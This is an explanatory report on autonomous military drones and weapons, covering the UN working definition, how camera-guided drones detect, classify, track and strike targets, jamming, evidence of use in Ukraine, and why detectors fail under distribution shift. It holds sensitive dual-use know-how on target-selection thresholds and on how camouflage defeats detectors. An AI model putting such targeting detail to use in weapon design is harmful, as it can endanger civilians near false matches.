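# Autonomous military systems in open environments: reliability, deception and dual use

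## What these systems are, how they work and where they are used

An autonomous military system is a military machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. Drones, ground vehicles, boats and missile batteries can all qualify. Some carry no weapon, such as a robot that hauls ammunition to a trench and steers around shell holes by itself. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category of weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks. Most recent systems of both kinds depend on learned perception, which is software that developers train on examples to find, classify or track objects in sensor data. Much of the public evidence about how these machines perform comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies build them quickly and film the results.

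### Where the definition draws the line

On 4 September 2026, after years of argument, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Aurel Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and it is the clearest official wording available. It describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Identifying means recognising an object as a possible target, selecting means choosing that object for attack, and engaging means attacking it.

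The word "capable" applies broadly. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said shortly before the adoption that the test was what a system can do, and that the group had considered wording about purpose or primary function and decided against it. On that reading, a drone with a switch for independent attack counts even when its crew leaves the switch off.

Telling a machine what to look for does not take it out of the category of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A commander might send a drone to search one valley for twenty minutes and attack any self-propelled gun there, but the drone's software still selects which object to hit. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a system is not excluded because an operator sets the target's parameters. The final text is worded differently, and the chair explained that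 the characterisation includes systems that pick their own objects within a class of targets. The text deals separately with a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. An order to attack any tank in a valley is therefore treated differently from an order to attack four particular tanks, although the same drone might carry out both.

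Sari identifies another ambiguity in the definition. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they operate together. In a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere confirms it and the nearest drone attacks, the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one strike to the next. EJIL: Talk! adds that equipment that merely could feed such a network might then need the legal review that states must conduct for new weapons. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn exclude decision-support systems, a large class of software that recommends targets to commanders. Humans then decide whether to proceed and pass the target on. The two positions conflict only if the recommendation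 goes straight to a drone without that human step.

Horowitz and Kahn's main complaint is that people want a yes or no answer when they should ask how autonomous a weapon is. Answering that question requires knowing what the weapon does between detecting something and hitting it.

### From camera image to attack

Suppose a small attack drone approaches a tree line where a self-propelled howitzer stands half under netting, with a farm tractor beside it and a burnt-out truck in the ditch. The steps below are typical of camera-guided machines, though makers divide them differently and many detectors find and classify objects in a single pass. The software is built for narrow tasks and is small enough to run on the drone's onboard computer. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear use yet for large language models inside the weapon itself.

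The camera produces a grid of pixels, say 1,280 across and 720 down, some thirty times a second. Blur, fog and glare can degrade the image, but distance reduces detail even on a clear day. Through a lens with a 100-degree view, a scene 500 metres away is nearly 1,200 metres wide. Each pixel then covers about 0.9 metres, so a seven-metre howitzer is seven or eight pixels long. At 100 metres the same gun spans nearly forty. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, relays a Ukrainian drone maker's complaint that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The small number of pixels on a target at that distance helps to explain the problem.

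Next, the detector takes the grid and outputs a list of rectangles, each around a patch that probably contains an object. In this scene it should draw three. It may miss the gun because netting breaks up the outline or because the gun is too small in the frame, and it may also draw a rectangle around a shadow or a woodpile.

The classifier takes the pixels inside each rectangle and puts out a score for every category that its developers gave it. In one common design the network produces a raw number z for each category and converts these into scores that add up to one:

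score for category i = e^(z_i) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

With the categories howitzer, tank and truck, raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 become scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model reports the highest as its confidence score. This list has no category for tractors or for "something else", so the tractor's scores are divided among the three military categories, and one of them can receive most of the total. The scores are only the result of arithmetic on pixels, so a score of 0.936 does not mean that 936 in every thousand such objects are howitzers.

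At the threshold, software compares the confidence score with a number that somebody chose before the flight, and the outcome is yes or no. The threshold and the list of hostile categories largely make up the target profile, the set of sensor features that a weapon treats as marking a target. Choosing the number involves a trade that no setting escapes. Take an invented case in which a drone's detector draws boxes around 10 howitzers and 200 other objects in the course of a search:

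| Threshold | Howitzers accepted | Howitzers missed | Other objects accepted | Share of accepted objects that are howitzers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 30 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 recovers four of the five missed guns but also flags 29 more objects that are not guns, because some howitzers under netting score lower than some tractors in the open. Better training can reduce this overlap in scores, while moving the threshold only changes which kind of error the user gets. The share in the last column also depends on what is on the ground. If the drone strays over a village with 200 similar objects and no howitzers, that share falls to zero at every threshold.

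A cheap one-way drone that finds nothing above its match threshold before the battery runs out is usually lost anyway, so its owner has a reason to lower the threshold and accept weaker matches. That choice endangers people near a false match.

Once a rectangle passes, the tracker combines its positions over successive frames into one continuous track and predicts where the object will appear next. It attaches a new rectangle to the old track when the two overlap or look alike. If dust hides the gun for half a second, the tracker may resume on something beside it. Stepanenko describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition (a drone that circles before diving onto a target), locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The footage does not show which step failed, but a track that jumped to a neighbouring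 object would look like this.

Guidance converts the track's position in the frame into commands for the motors or control surfaces. With the lens above, a gun 128 pixels to the right of centre is about 13 degrees off the drone's nose. A common rule, proportional navigation, turns the drone at a fixed multiple of the rate at which the line from drone to target is rotating. When that line stops rotating and the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on a collision course. Gusts, late frames and bad light cause misses. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) mentions reports that Russia's Yolka, a drone that rams other drones, does worse when its crew launches it towards the sun. A more serious problem is that guidance doesn't check again what the object is, so if the tractor passed the threshold, the drone flies into it as accurately as it would into a gun.

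Unarmed machines use the same steps to navigate. A ground robot's detector draws rectangles around rocks, ditches and people, a classifier scores them, a threshold determines which ones count as obstacles, a tracker follows those that move, and guidance steers around them. A boat does the same with buoys, driftwood and other vessels. A false obstacle causes a detour, while a missed one can cause a wreck, so a low threshold is often the careful choice for navigation, though it is reckless for a weapon. If the threshold is too low, the robot stops for tufts of grass, which is dangerous within range of enemy guns.

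### Which steps a person still performs

A remotely controlled drone may hold itself level, but its pilot finds and recognises the howitzer by eye, decides to attack and steers by hand until impact.

In systems with an operator-selected target and automatic final approach, a person still finds and recognises a howitzer, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. The software then takes over tracking and guidance. Horowitz and Kahn give an early example, the American bombs in Vietnam that steered themselves onto bridges humans had picked out. Because no classifier chooses the target, the software can't select a tractor by mistake, but a tracking error can still make the weapon hit the wrong thing.

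When a machine selects the target, software performs every step from detection to guidance. A person has chosen the categories, the threshold, the area and the moment of launch, but does not pick the specific object. The GGE's wording describes this arrangement. Because the wording covers what a weapon can do, it includes a drone that can work this way even on flights when an operator selects the target. Counts of autonomous weapons and autonomous strikes will therefore differ.

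News reports use "AI drone" for both automated arrangements, and sometimes for a remotely piloted drone whose software draws boxes on the pilot's screen. Much of the disagreement about what is in use comes from this inconsistent use of the term.

### Open and closed settings

Machines have selected targets for decades. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that in the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, which can detect incoming threats and fire at them faster than any person could. This was tolerable largely because of the setting. The missile defence zone around a warship at sea is nearly a closed setting, because very few kinds of object cross it. An object flying low towards the hull at several hundred metres per second is almost certainly a missile. The crew can list the exceptions in advance (mostly friendly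 aircraft) and switch the system to automatic only when they expect an attack.

An open environment is a setting whose objects, conditions and actors nobody can list in advance. A tree line where a howitzer sits under camouflage netting is one example. A week later there may be snow on the netting, a bus where a tractor had been, or a family loading a car. Speed and heading don't separate targets from everything else in such a setting, so the software has to go by appearance. Its training images may not match what is there, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift. The opponent can also change appearances deliberately, as navies did with dazzle paint in the First World War.

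Settings fall between completely closed and completely open. An airliner can stray into a missile defence zone, so the zone is not completely closed, and a stretch of mined no man's land with no civilians left is more closed than a town. Using the same software in a more open or more closed setting can matter more than any change to its threshold.

### Two senses of dual use

Dual use is the capacity of a technology, or of knowledge, to serve both civilian and military ends. Meduza traces the spread of precision drones to a massive civilian market in components, and commercial quadcopters made up most of the drone arsenals in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russian manufacturers used smuggled Jetson modules for autonomous targeting in the Lancet. These modules are small computers from the American company Nvidia that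 robotics firms buy for ordinary products. Ukraine's state programme Brave1 moves drones, machine vision and jamming equipment with civilian uses into combat within weeks. General-purpose AI models are also dual-use. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators are handing whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents.

Knowledge is also dual-use in that the same finding can help protect a detector or defeat it. Suppose an engineer discovers that netting over the barrel lowers a detector's score for a howitzer from 0.94 to 0.4. The drone's maker can collect images of netted guns and retrain the model, while an opposing artillery crew can buy netting. Such knowledge spreads even when nobody publishes it, because drones are captured in combat. Ruzic describes Russian intelligence reports on captured Bumblebees, Ukrainian attack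 drones financially backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The reports praised the drones' components and warned that the technology would prove effective.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone has to send video to its pilot and receive commands, usually by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, which can drown out the pilot's signal at the drone's receiver and stop the commands getting through. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 500 metres from the drone arrives 400 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. As the drone attacks, it gets closer to the enemy's jammers and further from its pilot, and when it dives, hills and trees start to block the link too.

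Automatic final approach lets a drone continue to its target after losing its radio link, because the pilot can mark the target while the link holds and the software needs no radio afterwards. Stepanenko says Ukraine pursued machine vision largely because drones were losing signal before they reached their targets. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, drones with these systems were far more likely to hit their targets in early tests, and by November 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of the systems, although only in a small part of its fleet.

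Automated guidance over the last few hundred metres is useless if the pilot loses the video feed before marking a target. In the summer of 2024, a Ukrainian drone company's chief executive explained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so drones struggled to keep their connection from launch. The only two remedies are a link that radio jamming cannot disrupt or a drone that finds its own target.

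Both armies first tried to protect the control link from jamming. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it and stays under remote control throughout its flight. Stepanenko describes both sides turning to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 because machine vision was not ready. The cable adds weight, though, and its length limits the drone's range. It also does not reduce the need for trained operators, which Meduza counts among the main weaknesses of drone warfare for armies already short of infantry. A drone that picks its own targets would ease both the labour shortage and the jamming problem.

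### What is in use in late 2026

Stepanenko's assessment of June 2025 found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Automatic final approach worked unevenly. The Ukrainian maker who complained about cameras called the technology "raw" and said that it worked normally on fixed-wing drones but struggled with moving targets on the small quadcopters used at the front. Target selection by machine had not gone beyond trials and announcements.

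Operators still control many of these systems remotely, including fibre-optic drones and probably many ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but this count does not show how much of the driving the robots did themselves.

Automatic final approach has advanced most since the baseline. According to Ruzic, the Bumblebee, whose software flies the final attack, had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and has flown thousands more since. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) ("AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield") reports that in August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had 46 AI products for drones available to units on its Brave1 Market, including modules for target recognition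 and automatic final guidance. The ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front. The 46 listings are evidence that the technology has become an ordinary product, but weaker evidence of how many drones carry it.

Accounts conflict over whether drones select their own targets. Meduza wrote in July 2026 that every drone still needs at least one human operator, and will for as long as drones have only elements of machine vision. It added that cheap attack drones usually cannot hunt for targets, because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), published in September 2026, likewise reports that AI helps with navigation and recognition under jamming but cannot fully replace the operator. In October, however, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, published an article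 by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator").

Read literally, the headline describes a machine selecting targets, but the quotation under it describes only detection. The speaker marvels that you may not even see the target while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it. The square helps a person who is still watching the screen, so the quotation fits automatic final approach or even remote control. If that range is right, it is still a real advance on the drones that could recognise nothing at 500 metres. It would probably also require a better camera, because a howitzer a kilometre away is under four pixels long through the wide lens described earlier.

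Russian wreckage provides better evidence against Meduza's "every". Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, reported that at least three examples of the V2U, a Russian drone that searches for targets and recognises objects, had no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Without a modem, nobody can mark a target or approve a strike after launch. A crew could still load a fixed target beforehand, but a drone built to search would hardly need one. In May 2025, a year before Meduza's article, Stepanenko described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets in combat without an operator's approval for the final strike. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in test groups of two to six.

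The evidence for Ukraine rests more on testimony. In June 2026, a report described a test near Chasiv Yar in which drones, once in "Terminator mode", killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. The drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi gives a similar account in Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, but his dates conflict, placing the tests both about two years earlier and during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. Stepanenko also lists a Ukrainian "mother drone" that officials said could find and strike targets on its own up to 300 kilometres away, but she judged it unclear how autonomous it really was.

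Most of the disagreement between these claims disappears once each is matched to the level of autonomy it describes. Meduza is right about most drones in the air, but there are exceptions if Beskrestnov's finds are what they seem. Since June 2025, automatic final approach has gone from an unreliable novelty to something units can order from a catalogue. The evidence for machine target selection is stronger than it was then, mostly on the Russian side, but nobody has shown that either army uses it at scale.

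Forecasts describe more autonomy than current systems have. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian drone entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk said there could be thousands of autonomous systems in place by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that such a system did not exist yet, though some devices had parts of it. In late September, McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, still called a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible only "within the next few years".

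## Why performance falls in unfamiliar conditions

A drone that picks its own targets uses software trained on images collected earlier, often in another place or season. Developers adjust the software until it does well on those images, but that does not guarantee it will do well on different ones. Armed forces that have checked have found some steep drops in performance.

### How the data can change

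Write x for an input, such as the patch of pixels inside one of the detector's rectangles, and y for its correct label, such as "howitzer". The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability of meeting each pairing of picture and label, so it covers both how often howitzers turn up and what they look like when they do. Distribution shift means that the pairings a system meets in use follow a different distribution from the ones in its training data:

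P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

A model can do well on the first distribution and badly on the second. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), a mathematical paper, notes that meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without some assumption about how the two differ. So engineers try to work out which part has changed. The joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

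P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each picture is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given picture shows a given kind of object. P(y) is how common each kind of object is, and P(x | y) describes the range of ways that kind of object can look.

A change in appearance alters the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x). Engineers call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Similarly, snow on a howitzer doesn't change the correct label, but the software was trained on few images like it. Smoke has the same effect, as does a camera that looks straight down when the training images were taken from the side. Faults in the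 machine can also cause this shift, such as a camera that starts to blur or a worn mounting that lets it vibrate.

A change in proportions, or label shift, alters P(y) but not P(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease, where infected people should look the same in both datasets but the share of people infected probably differs. Similarly, an army truck looks much the same at the front and fifty kilometres behind it, but in the rear it shares the road with many more civilian trucks.

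If a kind of object never appeared in training, its label had a probability of zero there. The farm tractor beside the howitzer was such an object, and the classifier had no category for it. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class as a form of label shift, but it is harder to deal with than a known change in proportions, because arithmetic can correct for that change but can't add a label that the software doesn't have.

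The correct label for the same input can also change, which engineers call concept shift. If an army starts carrying ammunition in bakery vans, the same picture of a bakery van needs a different label.

Conditions can be unfamiliar to the software even when the designers had them in mind. Hodge and colleagues describe a road sign that a car is meant to recognise but that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. A drone meant for Ukrainian winters could have the same problem if too few of its training images show snow.

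### One detector on two roads

Suppose a detector flags 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones, and 5,000 trucks pass beneath it. These invented figures show what happens when the proportions change, and then when the appearance changes too:

| Road | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the trucks are military | 2,250 of 2,500 | 50 of 2,500 | 98% |
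| 1 in 50 is military | 90 of 100 | 98 of 4,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 50 is military, and they look unfamiliar | 50 of 100 | 98 of 4,900 | 34% |

The detector is equally good at telling trucks apart in the first and second rows. It is 45 times as likely to flag a military truck as a civilian one (90% divided by 2%). The first road has one civilian truck for every military truck, so the odds that a flagged truck is military are 45 to 1. The shared road has 49 civilian trucks for every military one, so the odds drop to 45 to 49, slightly worse than even. For 98% of flagged trucks to be military again, the developers would have to cut false flags from 1 in 50 civilian trucks to 1 in 2,450.

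In the third row, something new about the military trucks, such as snow or a different model, cuts detection to 50%. The army now misses 50 of them instead of 10, and only one in three flagged trucks is military. These figures are optimistic because they assume that snow doesn't affect how the detector treats civilian trucks. If snow doubled the rate of false flags to 4%, only about one in five flagged trucks would be military.

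A mediocre detector can become usable when the share of hostile objects around it rises. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson relays an argument she heard about a war in the western Pacific. Once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, nearly everything left in it would be hostile, so software that can only detect that something is there may be good enough. The argument holds only if the civilian boats have actually left and the military knows where its own vessels are.

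### How a wrong answer gets a high score

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers, like the one in the howitzer example, must put every input into one of the classes they learned. The threshold would reject a tractor that received three middling scores, but the formula behind the scores doesn't guarantee that a tractor will always receive them.

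The scores depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 gave the howitzer category a score of 0.936. Raw numbers of −6, −9 and −10 are all low, but they have the same gaps and so give the same score. A score of 0.936 can therefore mean that the object matches a howitzer well, or that it matches a howitzer poorly and a tank and a truck even worse.

Unfamiliar objects can also score higher than familiar ones. Each raw number is usually a weighted sum of features the network detects, such as a long thin shape. If an unknown machine, perhaps a crane with a long boom, has those features twice as strongly as the howitzers in the training images did, the raw numbers can double to 8, 2 and 0, which raises the score to 0.997.

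Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. It raises the score of the correct class on the training images, which usually contain no unknown objects, so the detector is rarely penalized for giving one a high score. Many detectors do learn a "background" category, but only from whatever surrounded the targets in the training images, so it offers limited protection against new objects.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, point out that the problem is worst for objects that resemble a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured it on photographs of birds. A classifier built on DINOv2, a strong general-purpose image model, wrongly accepted 16% of the birds whose species it had never learned. Of the unknown birds it scored at 0.9 or above, it wrongly accepted 44%. Stronger image features improved accuracy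 on the known species but did not remove these confident errors. The test did not cover military targets, but a military truck and its civilian version can look at least as alike as two related bird species.

When people check only the doubtful cases, they miss the system's confident mistakes. A crew that reviews only detections scoring below 0.9, for example, will never see errors that score 0.9 or above. Raising the threshold won't reliably catch these errors, so engineers have developed separate methods for spotting unfamiliar input.

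### Failures on record

The best-known military example of high confidence in wrong answers is a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, described in December 2021, originally reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then searched for several missiles, using data from another sensor that viewed the scene from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

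The gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the poor performance. Simpson did not give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer. Military Times overstated the result in 2026 when it described it as accuracy in "real conditions", because Simpson was talking about a test.

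Project Maven provides more evidence that performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it later grew into a system that suggests targets to people. Maven is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but its detection software faces the same problem as a drone's. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the project, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

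In Ukraine, the software faced several kinds of shift at once. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that it failed to recognise objects in snow, which changed their appearance. It also failed to recognise tanks, which had been rare in the wars that supplied its early footage. It could not distinguish intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, so it was useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

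Manson had earlier reported for Bloomberg that soldiers correctly identified objects 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, findings that The Kyiv Independent relayed in 2024. The software was therefore well behind people even before the worst conditions are singled out. However, the 60% figure and the 30% figure for snow come from different tests and probably count different things, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much snow reduces accuracy.

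The Air Force program was an experiment in 2021, and Maven's trouble with snow dates from the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022. Both cases are good evidence that distribution shift can make a military detector fail, but they are too old to establish how often that happens today.

Maven also recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight according to Bateman and Manson. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). That figure measures output, which also drew on other sources, so it doesn't show how accurate the detector had become. The recovery was also partly luck, because a long line of tanks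 on a road is an unusually good source of training images. The algorithms would take longer to learn to detect a new weapon that appeared only in ones and twos.

Other failures have little to do with unfamiliar conditions. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed every video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off until analysts stopped using them. Better tracking between frames would reduce the flickering even in entirely familiar scenes.

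Two US Navy drone-boat accidents in 2025 are also examples of this. In July, during a test off California, one boat stalled and another ran into it at speed, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters reporter David Jeans quotes an anonymous person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software.

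Nothing in that account suggests that unfamiliar conditions caused the collision. The moving boat may have failed to recognise the stalled one, but there is no public evidence of this, and a boat that misses a command can cause a collision even if its vision system works correctly. To attribute a failure to distribution shift, investigators need a comparison in which the same system does well on familiar input and badly on unfamiliar input. The Air Force experiment provided one, as did Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines. Ocean spray, which Manson describes to The Wire China, is a clearer example of shift at sea. On boats with a single camera, one drop on the lens can interrupt tracking.

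### Training on footage from the war

Maven's retraining suggests that developers can remedy this by collecting images from the place where the system will work. Such images used to be scarce. Developers of driverless cars can film pedestrians from every angle, as Defense One notes, but few people can film Russian or Chinese missile launchers.

The war in Ukraine has increased the supply of drone footage. By December 2024, OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to The Japan Times (2024). In June 2026 an American company, Enabled Intelligence, began offering more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage for training. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reports that the footage has labels for aerial objects, vehicle types and ground activity. Approved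 users in Ukraine and NATO countries can get it.

The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type". That may be nearly true for Ukraine, and the footage should help detectors cope much better with snow and turretless tanks. But Ukraine has no jungle, where the Afghan models failed. Kant did not say where the footage came from and gave no figures for how much it improves a detector.

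Hours of video are a poor measure of variety because each frame is almost the same as the next. The Ukrainian defence ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, uses five million frames, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. At 30 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of video. If well chosen, those frames could still be more useful than months of unsorted video.

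Janes reported in August 2026 that, according to the ministry, a detection system trained on the platform finds 70% of all targets in real time and handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. That is encouraging for a system working at that scale in a real war, but the truck example also requires the share of civilian trucks flagged by mistake. Suppose the system found 70% of military trucks on the shared road. If it flagged 2% of civilian trucks, about 42% of its flags would be correct, and if it flagged 0.1%, about 93% would be. The true detection rate may also be lower than 70%, because it is hard to count all the targets when the enemy is hiding them.

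The same difficulty affects the training data. If the people labelling the footage miss a gun, it gets no label, and the model is trained to treat the netting over it as background. Footage also goes out of date as both armies adopt new vehicles and camouflage.

Fitting a system closely to one war can also make it perform worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested by its developers only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment that improves it for Europe may make it worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until it is used there. A detector that works very well in the Donbas because it was trained on Ukrainian footage could be a bad choice for Taiwan.

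### What newer general-purpose models add

Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images paired with text, offer another way to narrow the gap. They can match a picture to a description, so a user can ask for "farm tractor" without training a new category. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit such models with letting robots recognise objects they have not met before. But they warn that the models are still brittle when conditions differ from their training data, locate objects poorly and give unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

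These models are improving fast, but they still make most of their mistakes in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, sixteen correct answers in all, their average score fell to 86%.

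Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The models also repeatedly struggled with partly hidden or overlapping objects. More reasoning time improved results on visual tasks very little. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

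Two other benchmarks gave similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53% of 8,573 failed answers from 24 models to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved things the picture only implied, such as how many objects an obstacle was hiding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

Newer releases are narrowing the gap, however. On the visual questions in the Google test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the sixteen-answer standard 74% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met it 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2.

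None of this gives an error rate for a weapon. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their results overstate how often models fail at everyday visual tasks. The questions concern still images, and the models did not have to answer quickly, whereas a drone's detector may have a thirtieth of a second to process a grainy thermal frame in which the target is eight pixels long. The test also doesn't measure distribution shift, because it doesn't compare performance on images that resemble a model's training data with performance on images that don't.

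The old military results are also a poor guide to the new models. The 25% result from 2021 came from a specialised program trained on too narrow a set of missile images, and it doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform on the same images. Finding out would require testing both kinds of model on the same military footage, including footage from places that neither had been trained on. Even if the general-purpose model performed better, it would be far too large for a small drone's onboard computer. Developers could use it to label footage for training a smaller model, but they would then have to test the smaller model in the snow as well.

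## Recognising unfamiliar input and responding to it

A classifier that can only label objects as howitzers, tanks or trucks needs extra software, called an out-of-distribution detector or monitor, to flag that a tractor is none of these. The detector gives each input a novelty score, and if the score passes a limit, the system abstains, meaning it does not act on that input. Developers have to choose the limit before the flight. They also have to decide what the drone does after it abstains, which is often harder.

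In their review of these methods for safety engineering, Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors built into the model from monitors wrapped around it. A built-in monitor uses numbers that the detector already produces, so it needs little extra computing, which suits a small drone, but its quality depends on the detector's. A wrapped monitor is more independent of the detector but requires running another algorithm.

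### Four ways to score novelty

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score and abstains when it is low. This fails on confident mistakes, such as the crane that scored 0.997 as a howitzer. An alternative, the energy score, goes back to the raw numbers and takes the logarithm of the sum at the bottom of the confidence formula:

familiarity = ln(sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

This score is 4.07 for raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0, and −5.93 for −6, −9 and −10, so it separates two objects that had the same confidence. But the crane's raw numbers of 8, 2 and 0 give 8.00, which makes it look more familiar than a real howitzer. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores on images, in which none was best across all datasets and models, but plain confidence did best overall.

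Distance-based monitors compare an object's features with those of the training images. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average in units of the training data's spread. For a single feature x with average μ and standard deviation σ, it is |x − μ| ÷ σ. If the "long thin shape" feature averages 10 among the training howitzers, with a standard deviation of 2, a crane at 20 is five standard deviations away and the monitor rejects it. A civilian truck on a military chassis might be less than one away and be accepted. Irrelevant differences can also increase the distance. In the review's example, a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may become highly uncertain under a black ceiling, although the colour has no bearing on avoiding collisions.

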